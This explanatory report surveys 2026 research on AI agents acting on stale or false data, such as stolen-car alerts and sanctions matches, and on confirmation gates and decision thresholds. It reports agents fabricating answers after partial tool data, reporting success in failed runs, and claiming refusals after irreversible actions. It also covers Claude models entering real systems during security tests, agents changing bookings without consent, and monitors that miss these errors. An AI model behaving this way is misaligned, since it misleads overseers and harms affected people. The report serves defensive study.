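The instruction to compare worked best on false search results, but it also made agents reject some correct ones. If one search in ten returned a false result, this instruction would prevent about 0.8 false answers per 100 searches and lose about three correct answers. The two effects would balance if about 30 percent of results were false. That calculation treats both mistakes as equally bad, but they are not if one leads to a stop at gunpoint. The instruction to verify is a safer choice because it did not reduce accuracy, but agents that received it still adopted seven in ten false results.

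Reliability labels also helped little. Agents adopted 70.3 percent of the false results labelled "Low" and 74.9 percent of those labelled "High". The best training method rewarded a model for preferring answers that rejected false results. It reduced adoption by at most 4.7 percentage points, and the model with that reduction became 1.7 points less accurate when given correct results. Training on examples in which false results were rejected increased adoption in two of three models.

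### Errors without an error message

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) tested whether agents notice when a tool goes wrong during a task. Six models worked through 24 tasks, such as booking travel or trading shares in a simulated market, in a total of 1,920 trials. In most trials, one tool call failed. Sometimes the agent got an error message, for example because the tool had timed out or was no longer available. In other trials, the call appeared to succeed but returned a wrong value in the right format, such as a number that was 20 to 60 percent off or a list with an item missing.

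Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3 percent of trials with an error message but in only 58.8 percent of trials with a wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8 percent of comparable trials where nothing had gone wrong, so some of the 58.8 percent may be luck. If the agents were equally prone to false alarms when the value was wrong, they actually detected only about 44 percent of the wrong values.

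Suppose an agent with these rates handles 100 alerts, 30 of which contain a wrong value. It would question about 18 of those 30 and miss the other 12. It would also question about 19 of the 70 correct alerts, so a person who checked every alert it questioned would find an error in slightly less than half of them.

These rates come from another model's labels of what the agents wrote, so a problem that an agent detected but did not mention counted as missed. The model's labels matched a human coder's in 86 percent of the trials that both labelled.

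Kraishan also added a line to the prompt telling agents to check after every tool call whether the result was what they expected. Detection of wrong values went from 60.6 to 59.6 percent. Kraishan tested only one sentence, on two models from the same family, so a more specific instruction might still work.

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) examines the answers agents give after a failure. Across 2,100 runs, the researchers introduced nine kinds of fault while four agents worked with real files, databases and a local web server. Depending on the model, 6 to 26 percent of runs ended with the agent presenting a wrong or unsupported answer as fact.

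The kind of fault explained more of the variation in false answers than the choice of model did. When a tool returned only part of the data, agents gave a false answer in 38.3 percent of runs. When the operating system denied access to a file, they gave one in 15.3 percent of runs and mostly reported that they could not get the data. In one partial-data case, an agent added up the half of the rows it had received and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750.

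The researchers tested whether the content of a tool's response affected the agents' behavior by introducing a fault at the same point in each run and changing only what the tool returned. Agents fabricated an answer in 35.2 percent of runs when the tool returned misleading partial data, and in 16.0 percent when it returned an explicit refusal.

Agents seldom retried after receiving partial or malformed data, repeating the call at most once in 91 percent of such runs. Writing out their reasoning seems to have helped. When the researchers removed that step, fabrication rose from 17.3 to 25.6 percent across all faults. Kraishan found, however, that models built to reason at length detected problems 9.3 percentage points less often than their standard counterparts. Both results can be right, because the first compares the same agents with and without written reasoning, while the second compares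 different models.

Kaynar and colleagues also tested a monitor in which a stronger model watched the agent and program code checked whether the figures in the answer appeared in the tools' output. The monitor cut fabrication from 17.3 to 10.8 percent and raised the share of correct answers from 45.6 to 56.3 percent. With partial data, fabrication fell only from 38.3 to 32.1 percent. The monitor normally stepped in after an error message, and partial data produces none. The $32,000 total would also have passed a check against the tool's output, because it follows from the rows the agent received.

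An instruction to report missing data and never make up a value reduced the overall fabrication rate to 13.7 percent. But an agent can only report a gap it has detected, and with partial data the instruction didn't help. The rate there went from 38 to 40 percent.

### Why a stale record is the hard case

A stale record can look valid because it is correctly formatted, was once true, and still matches the theft report or warrant behind it. A database query returns it without an error message. If a recovered car is still listed as stolen, an agent that looks it up and answers "stolen" has not made anything up, so a monitor that compares the answer with the tool's output would approve it.

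The experiments suggest that each of these features makes errors harder to detect. Agents adopted plausible false answers, some of which had once been correct, almost twice as often as invented ones. They missed wrong values far more often than they missed error messages. Kraishan gives an outdated value from a cache, a temporary copy of data, as an example of an error that agents have to detect from the content alone. But most of these tests used values that were never true, so they don't isolate the effect of the data's age.

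*When Tools Silently Lie* (Tao and Yin, 2026) treats outdated information as a separate category of error. In its benchmark, ToxicBench, agents analyse small tables while a program alters what the tools return. Some agents received an outdated description of what the columns meant. They made a fresh check in 67 percent of these cases, more often than for any of the other six kinds of error compared, and got 65 percent of the tasks right.

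Outdated data is therefore not always the hardest kind to detect. These agents could compare the old description with the table, which may explain why they checked so often. Similarly, an agent can spot an outdated stolen-car record more easily if its tools also return a recovery date.

### Outdated memories

Agents that work over long periods keep notes, usually called memory, from earlier sessions. These notes are another copy of the facts and can go out of date, just as a hot list can.

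*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents 400 scenarios in which a user's remark makes an earlier statement out of date without directly contradicting it. For example, a user says they cycle to work and later mentions a broken leg. The best model tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 55.2 percent of the questions correctly.

Its results depended heavily on how the researchers asked. In the easier scenarios, where the old and new statements were about the same thing, such as the user's home city, it recognised that the old fact was outdated 92 percent of the time when asked directly. When it had to give advice that depended on the change, it succeeded 71 percent of the time. When the question was worded as if the old fact were still true, it corrected the mistake only 30 percent of the time. An instruction to "send a patrol after this stolen car" is also worded as if the record were correct,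 and an agent might follow it even if it could correctly answer "Is this car still stolen?"

As a remedy, the researchers proposed a memory system that selects which old memories to retire whenever new information arrives. It raised the score of a weaker model, GPT-4o-mini, from 8.7 to 68.0 percent. But when the model had to apply the new fact without a hint, it succeeded only 32 percent of the time in the easier scenarios and 43 percent in the harder ones.

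*When Does Memory Help?* (Mishra and Mishra, 2026) tested what agents do with updated facts, such as a refund amount that a customer and an agent renegotiated in a later session. With a memory system that overwrote old values, agents completed 70 to 100 percent of the tasks, depending on the model and the kind of work. With one that kept every entry and retrieved the most similar ones, they completed 30 to 95 percent. In one set of runs with the second system, the retrieved entries included the latest value in 55 cases, but the agent acted on it in only 30. The entries showed old and new values together without marking which was current.

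*When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (Nakayashiki, 2026) describes the experiment most like hit confirmation. An agent inherits six one-line memories and can look up the source records for two of them before making a business decision. One memory is a warning that a discount lost customers and that the company must not use it again. This ban was withdrawn in a newer record, but the agent sees that record only if it looks up the source of the warning.

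Six recent models, including Claude Opus 5, looked up that source about one time in five. When the ban was out of date, they followed it in 116 of 150 decisions. When the experimenter used one of the two look-ups to fetch the source for them, the number of decisions that matched the current record rose from 34 to 145 out of 150. The models used the correction well when they were given it but rarely looked for it themselves, and ten other models showed the same pattern.

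Nakayashiki tested several ways to get agents to choose the right check themselves. Showing the date of the latest source record next to each memory made no clear difference. Allowing four look-ups instead of two clearly helped, and agents then checked the outdated ban 88.7 percent of the time. With only two look-ups, a one-sentence instruction to prefer memories that state a limit on a possible action worked about as well as having the experimenter choose the check. The instruction did not identify the outdated memory, but it suited this test, in which the dangerous memory always stated a limit.

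The memory in that test also differed from an alert because it was an instruction not to do something, whereas a stale police record leads to action. Agents may be more willing to check one than the other, but the experiment does not show which.

An agent's past successes can also mislead it. Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Experience Rot*, had agents complete a task with a tool, then changed the tool without telling them. In one test, the researchers renamed a calendar tool's "attendees" field to "guests". Agents that had used the old version kept writing "attendees", and the tool accepted the request but saved the event with no participants.

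In tests where the documentation did not explain what a number meant, agents with no experience succeeded 63 percent of the time, compared with 100 percent for agents with up-to-date experience and 23 percent for those with outdated experience. Clear documentation did not solve the problem, because at most 6 percent of experienced agents looked at it before acting. With complete documentation, agents reported success in 347 of 348 failed runs.

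Telling agents about the update barely helped. Having them read back what the tool had saved helped, but took more than twice as many model calls. An agent at a bank could make a similar mistake if a sanctions list changed the number for its most serious category from 1 to 4. An agent that had handled hundreds of alerts under the old numbering might keep using it, while a new agent would be more likely to look up what the numbers mean.

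### What a second check returns

A second check helps only if it can return something different from the first. The main ToxicBench experiments altered only the first relevant result, so later queries returned correct data. Agents using Claude Haiku 4.5 got 89 percent of 118 tasks right with one attempt, and all 118 right when a second attempt started from scratch and its answer replaced the first.

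When the second attempt included the first answer and instructions to verify it, the score was only 90 percent. This suggests that seeing the first answer made the error harder to find, but the automatic scoring may have exaggerated the difference. Human reviewers rated both methods equally on a sample of 20 tasks.

Tao and Yin then controlled what data the agents could see on their second attempt. Agents that started again were right in all 48 runs with correct data, but in none of 48 when the program altered every relevant value. Agents that reviewed their earlier work were right in 47 runs with correct data and in none with altered data.

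In a larger set of 1,572 runs, later checks could also return false data. In 101 of these runs, agents made a fresh check and still gave the planted answer. In 78 of the 101, every relevant check had returned false data. A supervisor reading a log of these runs would see that the agent had checked, and might be wrongly reassured.

An agent also needs to check whether an action has already taken effect before repeating it. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) deals with actions that succeed even though the agent receives an error or an outdated reading. An agent that tries again may do the same thing twice. The proposed remedy is a small program that makes this check before allowing another attempt, and it improved reliability without any change to the model. If a patrol request timed out, for example, an agent could use such a check to avoid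 sending a second patrol.

### Incidents outside the laboratory

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models entered other organisations' systems during security tests. The models' instructions described their environment as a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. This false description had much the same role as a wrong database record.

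The models tended to disregard or misread evidence that the systems were real. One model recognised that a company was real but assumed it was a permitted target, partly because it had the same name as the fictional company in the exercise. This is a match error, similar to the one that linked Sergio Ramirez to the sanctions list.

Anthropic also showed individual tool results from one incident to fresh copies of the model involved, without the earlier history. These copies were much more likely to interpret the results as signs of a real system. This suggests that a reviewer should look at the evidence before reading the agent's explanation. In that incident, a monitor that read the model's reasoning would have accepted its claim that everything was simulated.

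Wrong information only partly explained the harmful actions. When Anthropic edited the evidence to make the simulation less believable, the same model still took harmful actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic describes this as both recklessness and biased reasoning. In a simulated version of the test, two newer models behaved harmfully about 30 percent of the time, compared with about 80 percent for the earlier model. The tests ran without some of the safeguards on released models, and Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use.

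A less dramatic case comes from Amazon, whose online shop had outages that the Financial Times reported on in March 2026. According to Fortune (2026), the newspaper had seen an internal document that listed AI-assisted changes as a factor, but somebody deleted that reference before the meeting about the outages. Amazon denied that AI-written code had caused any of the incidents, but confirmed that in one of them an engineer had followed "inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki".

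Amazon calls this a user error unrelated to AI, and says its systems let the error have a wider effect than it should have. It did not identify the outage or say how much damage the advice caused, so the severity of such errors can't be judged from this case. Amazon does confirm that an outdated page led to a wrong action through an AI tool. The engineer could have checked the advice first, but would not have had that chance if an agent had been allowed to make the change itself.

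### From answering questions to handling alerts

Question-answering tests may overstate how well agents would resist false data in alerts. A model's training data can include the fact that Laika orbited the Earth, but not whether police recovered a particular car yesterday. Yang and colleagues found that agents adopted false answers more often when the facts changed quickly. The 56.4 percent figure covers questions that models could answer without the tool, so it has no direct equivalent for stolen cars. The 68.0 percent figure is a closer comparison, but an agent that also received the car's description and the record owner's contact details might do much better.

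How false data reaches an agent can greatly affect whether the agent adopts it. Agents adopted a false calculation 40.2 percent of the time when it came from a tool, but only 1.8 percent of the time when the same number came from the user. The two set-ups differed in other ways, such as whether the agent had a tool available. Even so, a test that pastes a database record into a prompt could seriously underestimate how often agents adopt false data.

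An AI agent that states a fact correctly may still not take the right action. In a small additional test by Mishra and Mishra, Claude Opus 4.8 had the full history of earlier sessions but completed only 75 percent of the tasks, while the three models in the main study had completed all of them. Opus often quoted the right refund amount but declined to pay it without a supervisor's confirmation, because the only evidence of approval was its own earlier messages repeating the customer's claims. This counted as a failure in the test, but a bank or police force would want similar caution when the origin of a record is unclear. Claude Sonnet 5 did not show the same caution, so an organisation cannot assume that a newer model will.

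A test can also make agents look more careful than they are in use. Xu and colleagues found that adding one checking step to a history written by researchers removed most of the harm from outdated experience, because agents copied the check. An agent tested on case files that include such checks might therefore confirm its alerts during the test but stop once its memory fills with cases in which nobody checked.

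A better test would replay real alerts whose outcomes are known, giving the agent the same tools and data it would have at work. Researchers could start with the 161 false alerts in the Los Angeles review. If the police had kept what the database showed at the time, researchers could estimate the share of these alerts an agent would have acted on, to within about eight percentage points. They would also need to count how many of the stolen cars in the review the agent let go, since an agent that never acted would get a perfect score on the false alerts.

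## Deciding when an agent should confirm before acting

An agent that receives an alert can act, confirm the alert first, or decline to act. Confirming is useful because AI agents often miss outdated data. But checks take time and money, and some actions are so minor that an occasional mistake matters less than the time and money needed to check every alert. An agent that declines the proposed action can still propose a milder one or pass the case to a person.

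The agent has to decide whether to proceed before it acts. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that carried out an irreversible action and only then claimed to have refused.

### A check must be able to change the decision

The value of information is the expected improvement in the outcome from seeing the result of a check before deciding. A check is worth making only if this value outweighs the burden of making it. If the agent would do the same thing whatever the result, the value is zero, even if the agent learns a lot. The idea dates from the 1960s, and *Value of Information* (2026) applies it to deciding when an AI agent should interrupt its user.

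Doctors reason about tests in the same way. *Rational use of Xpert testing in patients with presumptive TB* (Decroo, Henríquez-Trujillo and colleagues, 2017) discusses HIV-positive patients in Uganda, about 17 percent of whom had tuberculosis. A calculation for Rwanda suggested that treatment is worthwhile if the probability of disease is above 12 percent, so without a test a doctor should treat these patients. The Xpert test is useful here because a negative result would lower the probability to about 7 percent, and the doctor would then withhold treatment. If a patient's symptoms already put the probability above about 28 percent, even a negative result would leave it above 12 percent, so the doctor should treat that patient without waiting for the test, unless the test is also needed to detect drug resistance.

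*From Questions to Decisions* (2026) tests whether agents can tell which missing facts matter to a decision. An agent has to draw up a plan, and a person knows some facts that are missing from the records. A few of these facts would change the best plan, and a good agent asks about those. The rest are controls that would not change it.

### The three ranges

*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) turns this principle into a rule for agents that act on stored information. In its example, an agent saved a delivery address sixty days ago. The agent can use the address unchecked to send routine printed documents, but should confirm it before sending something valuable. The address's age, source and apparent reliability are the same in both cases, so a score based on the record alone can't determine whether to check it.

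The simplest version of the rule uses five quantities:

- p is the chance that the record is wrong. For an alert, it should be the chance that the alert is false for any reason, including a match error.
- θ (theta) is the cost of acting on a wrong record.
- κ (kappa) is the cost of declining.
- c is the cost of the check.
- r is the reliability of the check, meaning the chance that it gives the right answer.

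Acting on a correct record costs nothing. If κ is 1, the other costs are multiples of the cost of declining.

Suppose p = 0.3, κ = 1, c = 0.05 and r = 0.95. Here p is roughly the share of false alerts in the Los Angeles review, but the other values are assumptions. Nobody appears to have measured r for police hit confirmation.

The check can confirm the record correctly (0.7 × 0.95 = 0.665) or by mistake (0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015), so the agent gets a "yes" 68 percent of the time. Bayes' rule then gives the chance that the record is wrong after each answer:

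After a "yes": 0.015 / 0.68 = 2.2 percent

After a "no": 0.285 / 0.32 = 89 percent

An agent that acts only after a "yes" always pays for the check, declines 32 percent of the time and acts wrongly 1.5 percent of the time. The expected costs of the three options are:

Act now: 0.3θ

Confirm first: 0.05 + 0.32 + 0.015θ = 0.37 + 0.015θ

Decline: 1

Acting and confirming are equally good when θ is about 1.3, and confirming and declining are equally good when θ is 42. The agent should therefore act if θ is below about 1.3, confirm if it is between about 1.3 and 42, and decline if it is above 42.

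A check has no value if it cannot change the decision. With the same numbers and a θ of 10, acting without a check has an expected loss of 3. Checking and then acting regardless of the answer raises the total to 3.05, while declining after a "no" reduces it to 0.52. Wang and colleagues point out that a program will never find a check worth making if it measures only how far the check lowers the expected harm of a fixed action.

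When the most is at stake, the agent should decline without checking. Even a "yes" leaves a 2.2 percent chance of error, which makes acting worse than declining if θ is above about 45. Between 42 and 45, the check could change the decision, but the gain would be smaller than the cost of checking. A more reliable check raises the upper limit on θ, which is about 215 with r = 0.99 but only 9.5 with r = 0.8. A perfect check has no upper limit, provided it costs less than 0.7 in this example.

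### A letter, an account freeze and an armed stop

The table applies the rule to three actions, using invented values of θ. The letter asks a bank customer to update personal details, and the freeze stops the customer from using an account. The armed stop is the kind that Brian Hofer and Denise Green experienced.

| Action | θ | Expected cost of acting now | Expected cost of confirming and acting only on a "yes" | Expected cost of declining | Best option |
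|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.38 | 1 | Act |
| Account freeze | 10 | 3 | 0.52 | 1 | Confirm |
| Armed stop | 200 | 60 | 3.37 | 1 | Decline |

Officers who decline the armed stop can still follow the car, make an ordinary stop or gather more evidence. In this example, one "yes" is not enough to justify drawing guns, but two might be. Suppose the police ask both the agency that entered the record and the car's owner whether the car is still missing, and each answer is 95 percent reliable and independent of the other. After two "yes" answers, the chance that the record is wrong is about 0.12 percent. The expected loss from this plan is about 0.60, less than the loss from declining.

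A program that considers only one check at a time would miss this plan, because neither check is worth making alone. Wang and colleagues' gate, software that holds an action until set conditions are met, can therefore look two checks ahead. In development tests, this raised the share of safe actions that the gate let through from 17 to 100 percent.

### What happened in ToolSandbox

The researchers tested the gate in ToolSandbox, a simulated environment in which agents do things such as send messages and change a phone's settings. An agent first stored facts in its memory. In most cases, the researchers then changed the environment without telling the agent. They recorded the first action with outside consequences that the agent proposed from memory. They ran the 640 test instances with three random seeds, which varied the answers the simulated checks gave.

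| Policy | Harmful proposals carried out | Cases with any approved action | Average cost of checks | Harm from any cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always act | 66.67% | 100% | 0 | 68.75% |
| Check everything | 23.67% | 62.67% | 1.98 | 28.02% |
| Gate | 0% | 44.17% | 1.22 | 7.03% |

The column for harmful proposals leaves out 40 cases where the agent chose the wrong action or misunderstood the request, because checking its memory could not have corrected those errors. In 400 of the remaining 600 cases, the proposed action would have done harm. The gate stopped all 400 harmful actions and let through all 200 safe ones.

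The gate was less restrictive than the 44.17 percent figure suggests, since only 24 percent of cases ended in a refusal. In another 31.83 percent, the agent used what it had learned to finish without further action. Of the 44.17 percent, safe original actions made up 33.33 percentage points, and the rest were new actions that agents proposed after the gate had found an error.

Some harm remained under the policy of checking everything, partly because some checks were unreliable. The researchers made some right only 70 or 90 percent of the time, made others contradict each other, and put some out of service. The policy ran the usable checks that fitted its budget, declined if an important fact remained unknown, and otherwise acted without calculating whether the remaining risk was acceptable. The gate did calculate the risk, and refused to act if the chance of a serious loss was above 5 percent.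 The paper does not break down the remaining harm by cause.

The gate's 0 percent also does not rule out harmful actions. The last column covers all 640 instances and counts every harmful action, including those caused by bad planning. For example, a bank agent that correctly confirmed a sanctions match could still freeze the wrong customer's account because it had misread its instructions.

Results were weaker in AppWorld, another simulated environment, where the researchers tested only the core of the method. On 100 tasks, each run with both current and outdated memories, the gate reduced the rate of harmful proposals carried out from 18.95 to 7.89 percent. But agents completed 28 percent of the tasks with the gate, compared with 35.5 percent when they always acted. Checking everything reduced harm slightly further, to 6.32 percent, but lowered task completion to 11 percent.

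The gate can also check only the facts it identifies as important to an action. In tests on unfamiliar kinds of data, it missed some important facts, and 15 percent of cases ended with a harmful proposal being carried out. A police agent with this weakness might confirm that a grey truck is stolen without checking that the vehicle in front of the officer is that truck.

### Whose costs count

An organisation can make almost any action look acceptable by not counting the harm to other people. If a bank counts only the phone call and apology it would have to make after a mistaken freeze, θ might be 1, and its agent should freeze the account without checking. If the bank also counts the customer's missed rent payment, θ might be 10, and the agent should confirm first.

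In an experiment, Wang and colleagues changed the size of the loss but kept the action and the evidence the same. At the highest loss level, the gate ran checks in 62.8 percent of cases and let no harmful action through. At the middle level, it ran checks in only 15.8 percent, and 64.2 percent of cases ended in harm. The gate had worked as designed, because the losses entered were small enough for it to skip most checks. The researchers recommend that organisations document and audit the losses they enter.

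The cost of declining, κ, can also distort the decision. A bank that fears a large fine for missing a sanctioned customer might set κ at 20. The formula then favours freezing the account at once, even with θ at 10, because acting has an expected cost of 3 and confirming has one of about 6.6. Confirming costs more because the agent would decline after each "no", at a cost of 20.

This result comes partly from a simplification in the formula, which applies κ even when the agent is right to decline. A regulator would not fine a bank for leaving open the account of a customer who was wrongly flagged. Suppose instead that declining has a cost only when the alert is correct. The bank sets that cost at about 28.6, which keeps the average before any check at 20. After a "no", the alert is probably false, so declining has a much lower expected cost than the formula assumes. Confirming then has an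 expected cost of about 1.2, well below the cost of acting. With the original average of 1, the same correction makes confirmation worthwhile for any θ between about 0.35 and 60, so the simple formula understates how often an agent should check.

US constitutional law also requires officials to consider the person affected. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a man argued that the government could not end his disability benefits without first giving him a hearing. The Supreme Court weighed his interest in the payments, the risk of error and the likely value of another safeguard, and the government's interest, including the burden of providing that safeguard. These factors resemble θ, p, the value of the check and c. The court decided that no prior hearing was necessary, partly because recipients could see the evidence and reply in writing before payments stopped, and could recover missed payments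 if they later won. Similar protections might justify a lighter check before a bank freezes an account, but they would do less for someone bitten by a police dog, because later payment cannot undo the injury.

Akewar and Ranjan (2026), in *SafeCommit*, instead propose that an agent should act only if the action is safe under every plausible explanation of the evidence. This rule does not require a numerical estimate of the harm. For a stolen-car alert, the explanations might be that the car is still missing, that police have recovered it, or that the camera misread the plate. The agent looks for a check that rules out the explanations under which acting would be unsafe, and declines to act if it cannot rule them out.

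In a simulation, agents that acted on the best-supported explanation did something unsafe in 41.2 percent of cases. With the stricter rule, this fell to 2.6 percent, and agents needed about one check for every two cases. However, the true explanation was always among those the agent considered, and the method's guarantee is weaker if the agent might overlook it. An organisation also has to choose the maximum acceptable share of unsafe actions. The simulation used 5 percent, which would be far too high for armed stops.

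### Badly estimated probabilities

An agent can apply the three-range rule correctly and still make bad decisions if its estimate of p is wrong. If it estimates that 5 percent of records are wrong when the true figure is 30 percent, it will act without checking when θ is below about 3, instead of 1.3, and rely on a single check until θ reaches about 340, instead of 42. At θ = 100, it will confirm and then act on a "yes", with a true expected loss of 1.87, compared with 1 for declining.

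An estimate of p will be too low if it leaves out some kinds of error. In the earlier example of a camera and a hot list, 30 percent of the listed records were out of date, but 66 percent of alerts were false once misread plates were included. If p is 0.66, a single check can justify acting only when θ is about 9 or less.

Agents' own confidence is a poor substitute for measured error rates. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found that some agents predicted a 77 percent success rate but completed only 22 percent of their tasks. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents' confidence was consistently too high but still helped to rank cases by certainty. An organisation could use this ranking to decide which alerts a person should read first, but should not enter the confidence scores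 into the formula as probabilities.

Those studies measured agents' confidence in their own work, whereas Wang and colleagues tested estimates of whether stored facts were wrong. With the raw confidence scores, their gate ran no checks and let harmful proposals through in 65.83 percent of cases, almost as often as with no gate. After they adjusted the scores using past cases with known outcomes, that rate fell to zero. When they used only a tenth of those past cases, the rate was 3.4 percent, and the gate also blocked 14 percent of safe actions.

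In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) also recommend estimating the probabilities separately and then giving them to the agent. They found that even in simple settings, agents failed to weigh the drawbacks of a check against its benefits. This was true both of agents that were only prompted and of agents trained by trial and error. To use this approach, police would need a log of which past alerts turned out to be false.

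### Checks that share the record's error

The formula holds only if a check is equally reliable whether the record is right or wrong, which is not true of a second query to an outdated database. Suppose the check wrongly confirms half of the wrong records and is 95 percent reliable on all others. After a "yes", the chance that the record is wrong is then about 19 percent, not 2.2 percent. The upper limit for confirming falls from 42 to about 5, so a "yes" would no longer justify freezing the account in the earlier example.

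Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this problem in simulations in *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI*. Agents proposed changes to computer systems, such as restarting a job or changing someone's access rights, and each change went ahead only if two AI models both approved it. The table shows how many unsafe proposals the models approved.

| Reviewers | Both use the same underlying source | One uses an independent source |
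|---|---|---|
| The same model twice | 74.2% | 33.3% |
| Two different models | 62.9% | 22.9% |

Adding an independent source reduced approvals of unsafe proposals by about 41 percentage points, while using a different model reduced them by only about 11. When an outdated shared source was the only fault, two different models approved 81.7 percent of unsafe proposals, compared with 7.3 percent when one of them used the independent source. When every source was faulty, they still approved 41.4 percent.

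The independent source also led reviewers to reject more safe proposals. With two different models, this reduced the share of tasks completed safely without human help from 40.6 to 27.5 percent. The reviewers were small models that ran on a laptop, and the benefit did not appear in a separate test on financial questions, where one model rejected every answer regardless of the evidence.

More capable models might judge the evidence better but still make the same mistakes as each other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors overlapped more when they were individually accurate or came from the same developer. A bank that asks two leading models to read the same customer file should not treat their agreement as two independent confirmations.

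### When waiting does harm

The cost of a check, c, includes any harm that happens while the agent waits. In the original example, a check is never worthwhile if c is above 0.63. In that case, the agent should act if θ is below about 3.3 and decline if θ is higher.

An emergency usually raises the cost of declining as well. Suppose a plate reader flags a car that may be carrying an abducted child. Police might set κ at 10, and c at 7 because the car could disappear during a ten-minute wait. If a mistaken ordinary stop has a cost of 5, stopping the car immediately has an expected cost of 1.5, which is lower than either alternative. A mistaken armed stop still has a cost of 200, so making one immediately would have an expected cost of 60, compared with 10 for declining. With these numbers, the emergency justifies an ordinary stop without confirmation, but not one at gunpoint. The result could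 change if officers had independent reason to think the driver was armed, since an ordinary stop would then be more dangerous for them.

Doctors make a similar distinction, according to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*. They may treat a patient for malaria even if the diagnosis is not very likely, because the disease can kill quickly. But they want to be nearly certain that a patient has cancer before starting chemotherapy.

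An agent can often reduce the harm from waiting by first taking a reversible step. A bank's agent could hold one payment for an hour while it checks a sanctions match, instead of freezing the whole account. Under the Illinois State Police rule, officers may similarly detain someone at the scene on an unconfirmed hit but may not arrest them. Even a temporary step can do harm, since a held payment may be someone's rent and a detained driver may be in handcuffs. The agent should apply the three-range rule to the temporary step too, using a separate value of θ for that step.

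### Fixed rules and calculated ones

Police do not calculate θ before they confirm an NCIC hit. The rule, as the U.S. Department of Justice summarises it, is the same for a car stolen yesterday and one stolen three years ago, and for a careful police force and one that often forgets to clear its records. It therefore requires some checks that a calculation would show to be unnecessary. A calculation would also require a check before a stop at gunpoint, which is not on the rule's list of actions that need confirmation.

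A fixed rule is much easier to audit than a calculated decision. An inspector can compare the time of the confirmation message with the time of the arrest. To audit a calculated decision, the inspector would need to know all five values the agent used and judge whether they were reasonable. An organisation could also weaken a calculated rule without openly breaking it. In the original example, the agent has to confirm before acting when θ is 1.4, but not if somebody lowers θ to 1.2.

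An auditor of either kind of rule can't judge the check from the times of a message and an arrest alone. The auditor would also need to find out how often the check gives the right answer.

Zheng and colleagues compared fixed checks with a program that chose among 37 checking plans, based on information such as the age of the data and the condition of the source. Compared with always consulting two models with the same source, the program reduced unsafe actions from 27.8 to 12.7 percent of cases and increased the share of tasks completed safely without human help from 40.6 to 51.7 percent, at roughly the same cost. Compared with always using one independent source, it reduced unsafe actions from 16.5 to 5.7 percent at about the same cost, with almost no change in completed tasks. Part of this second reduction came from passing 16.6 percent of cases to a person, who was assumed in the simulation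 never to make a mistake.

The program was easier to audit than most calculated rules because it kept its choices in a lookup table that a person could read. But its safety depended on having met the relevant kinds of fault in training. The target was at most 5 percent unsafe actions, yet in tests on faults left out of training, unsafe actions reached 26 percent with one fault and 16 percent with another. A fixed check of the independent source did worse on the first, at 31.9 percent, and better on the second, at 7.8 percent.

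An organisation can combine the two approaches by doing the calculation in advance and writing the results as a short list of fixed rules. With the values used here, a bank's agent could send a letter without a check but would have to confirm a match before freezing an account. A police agent would need two independent confirmations before recommending an armed stop. An inspector could check whether the agents had followed the rules, and the organisation could revise the rules when records of past alerts showed that p or r had changed.

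## Building a confirmation step into an agent

Suppose a US bank uses an AI agent to handle sanctions alerts. A customer, Daniel Reyes, asks to send $2,400 to his landlord, and an alert matches his name to that of a man on OFAC's sanctions list. The agent can look up customers and sanctions entries, hold a payment and freeze an account. A mistaken freeze could leave Reyes without money for rent or food. But if he is the listed man and the payment goes out, the bank may break the law. With the values used earlier, a freeze needs confirmation under the three-range rule.

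### A gate in front of the freeze

The bank could build a gate that blocks the agent from freezing an account until the gate has the confirmations it needs. Without one, the agent may not follow a written instruction to confirm a match first. A monitor that reads the agent's log could warn somebody about an unconfirmed freeze, but the warning would come too late, much as news of Bennie Herring's recalled warrant arrived after his arrest.

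τ-bench (tau-bench), a family of tests in which agents serve simulated customers, has provided good evidence that an instruction to confirm is not enough. Its airline policy requires an agent to describe any change to a booking and get an explicit "yes" before making it. In *Concordat*, Sikaroudi (2026) had the simulated customers respond to the agent's first request by telling it to stop asking and get on with it. They would say yes only if it asked again. Claude Haiku 5.5 changed bookings without a yes in 29 of 128 runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 13 of 50. With cooperative customers, Haiku had always waited for the yes.

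Sikaroudi proposes a remedy, software also called Concordat. It offers the model only the tools that it may use at that point in the conversation, so the tools that change bookings appear only after a yes. Agents using it made no unconfirmed changes, but that was certain in advance because the software and the scoring used the same test for a yes. A more informative result is that the agents completed about as many tasks as before. With Haiku they completed 105 of 128, down from 112, and with GPT-4.1 they completed 22 of 50, up from 20.

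The bank's agent should likewise have no freeze tool until the confirmations have arrived. This works only if the agent has no other way to freeze an account. For example, a programmer might later add an "urgent freeze" tool and forget to put it behind the gate. Concordat rejects an extended version of an agent if a new tool would let the agent skip a required step. Look-ups don't have to go through the gate. In the design Wang and colleagues tested, only actions that change something or affect the outside world have to pass through it.

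A high τ-bench score does not show that an agent waits for consent. In Sikaroudi's first set of Haiku runs under pressure, 8 of the 13 tasks with an unconfirmed change still got full marks, because the bookings ended up as expected. In OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench* (2026), a leaderboard for a later version of the airline test, Claude Fable 5 ranked first at the end of October with 79.9 percent. The scoring compares the final database with the correct one and searches the agent's messages for required text. If the correct outcome is to change nothing, an agent that refuses every request can pass.

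The family's banking tasks are harder. In *τ-knowledge*, from τ-bench's developer Sierra, agents have to find the right procedures among 698 documents. In March 2026 the best model passed 25.5 percent of the tasks on its first try. At the start of December, Qwen3.8 Max had the best score on Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, at 51.3 percent. An agent that fails half of these tasks could easily overlook a confirmation rule in a manual, so the bank should build the rule into the gate.

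### A reversible step first

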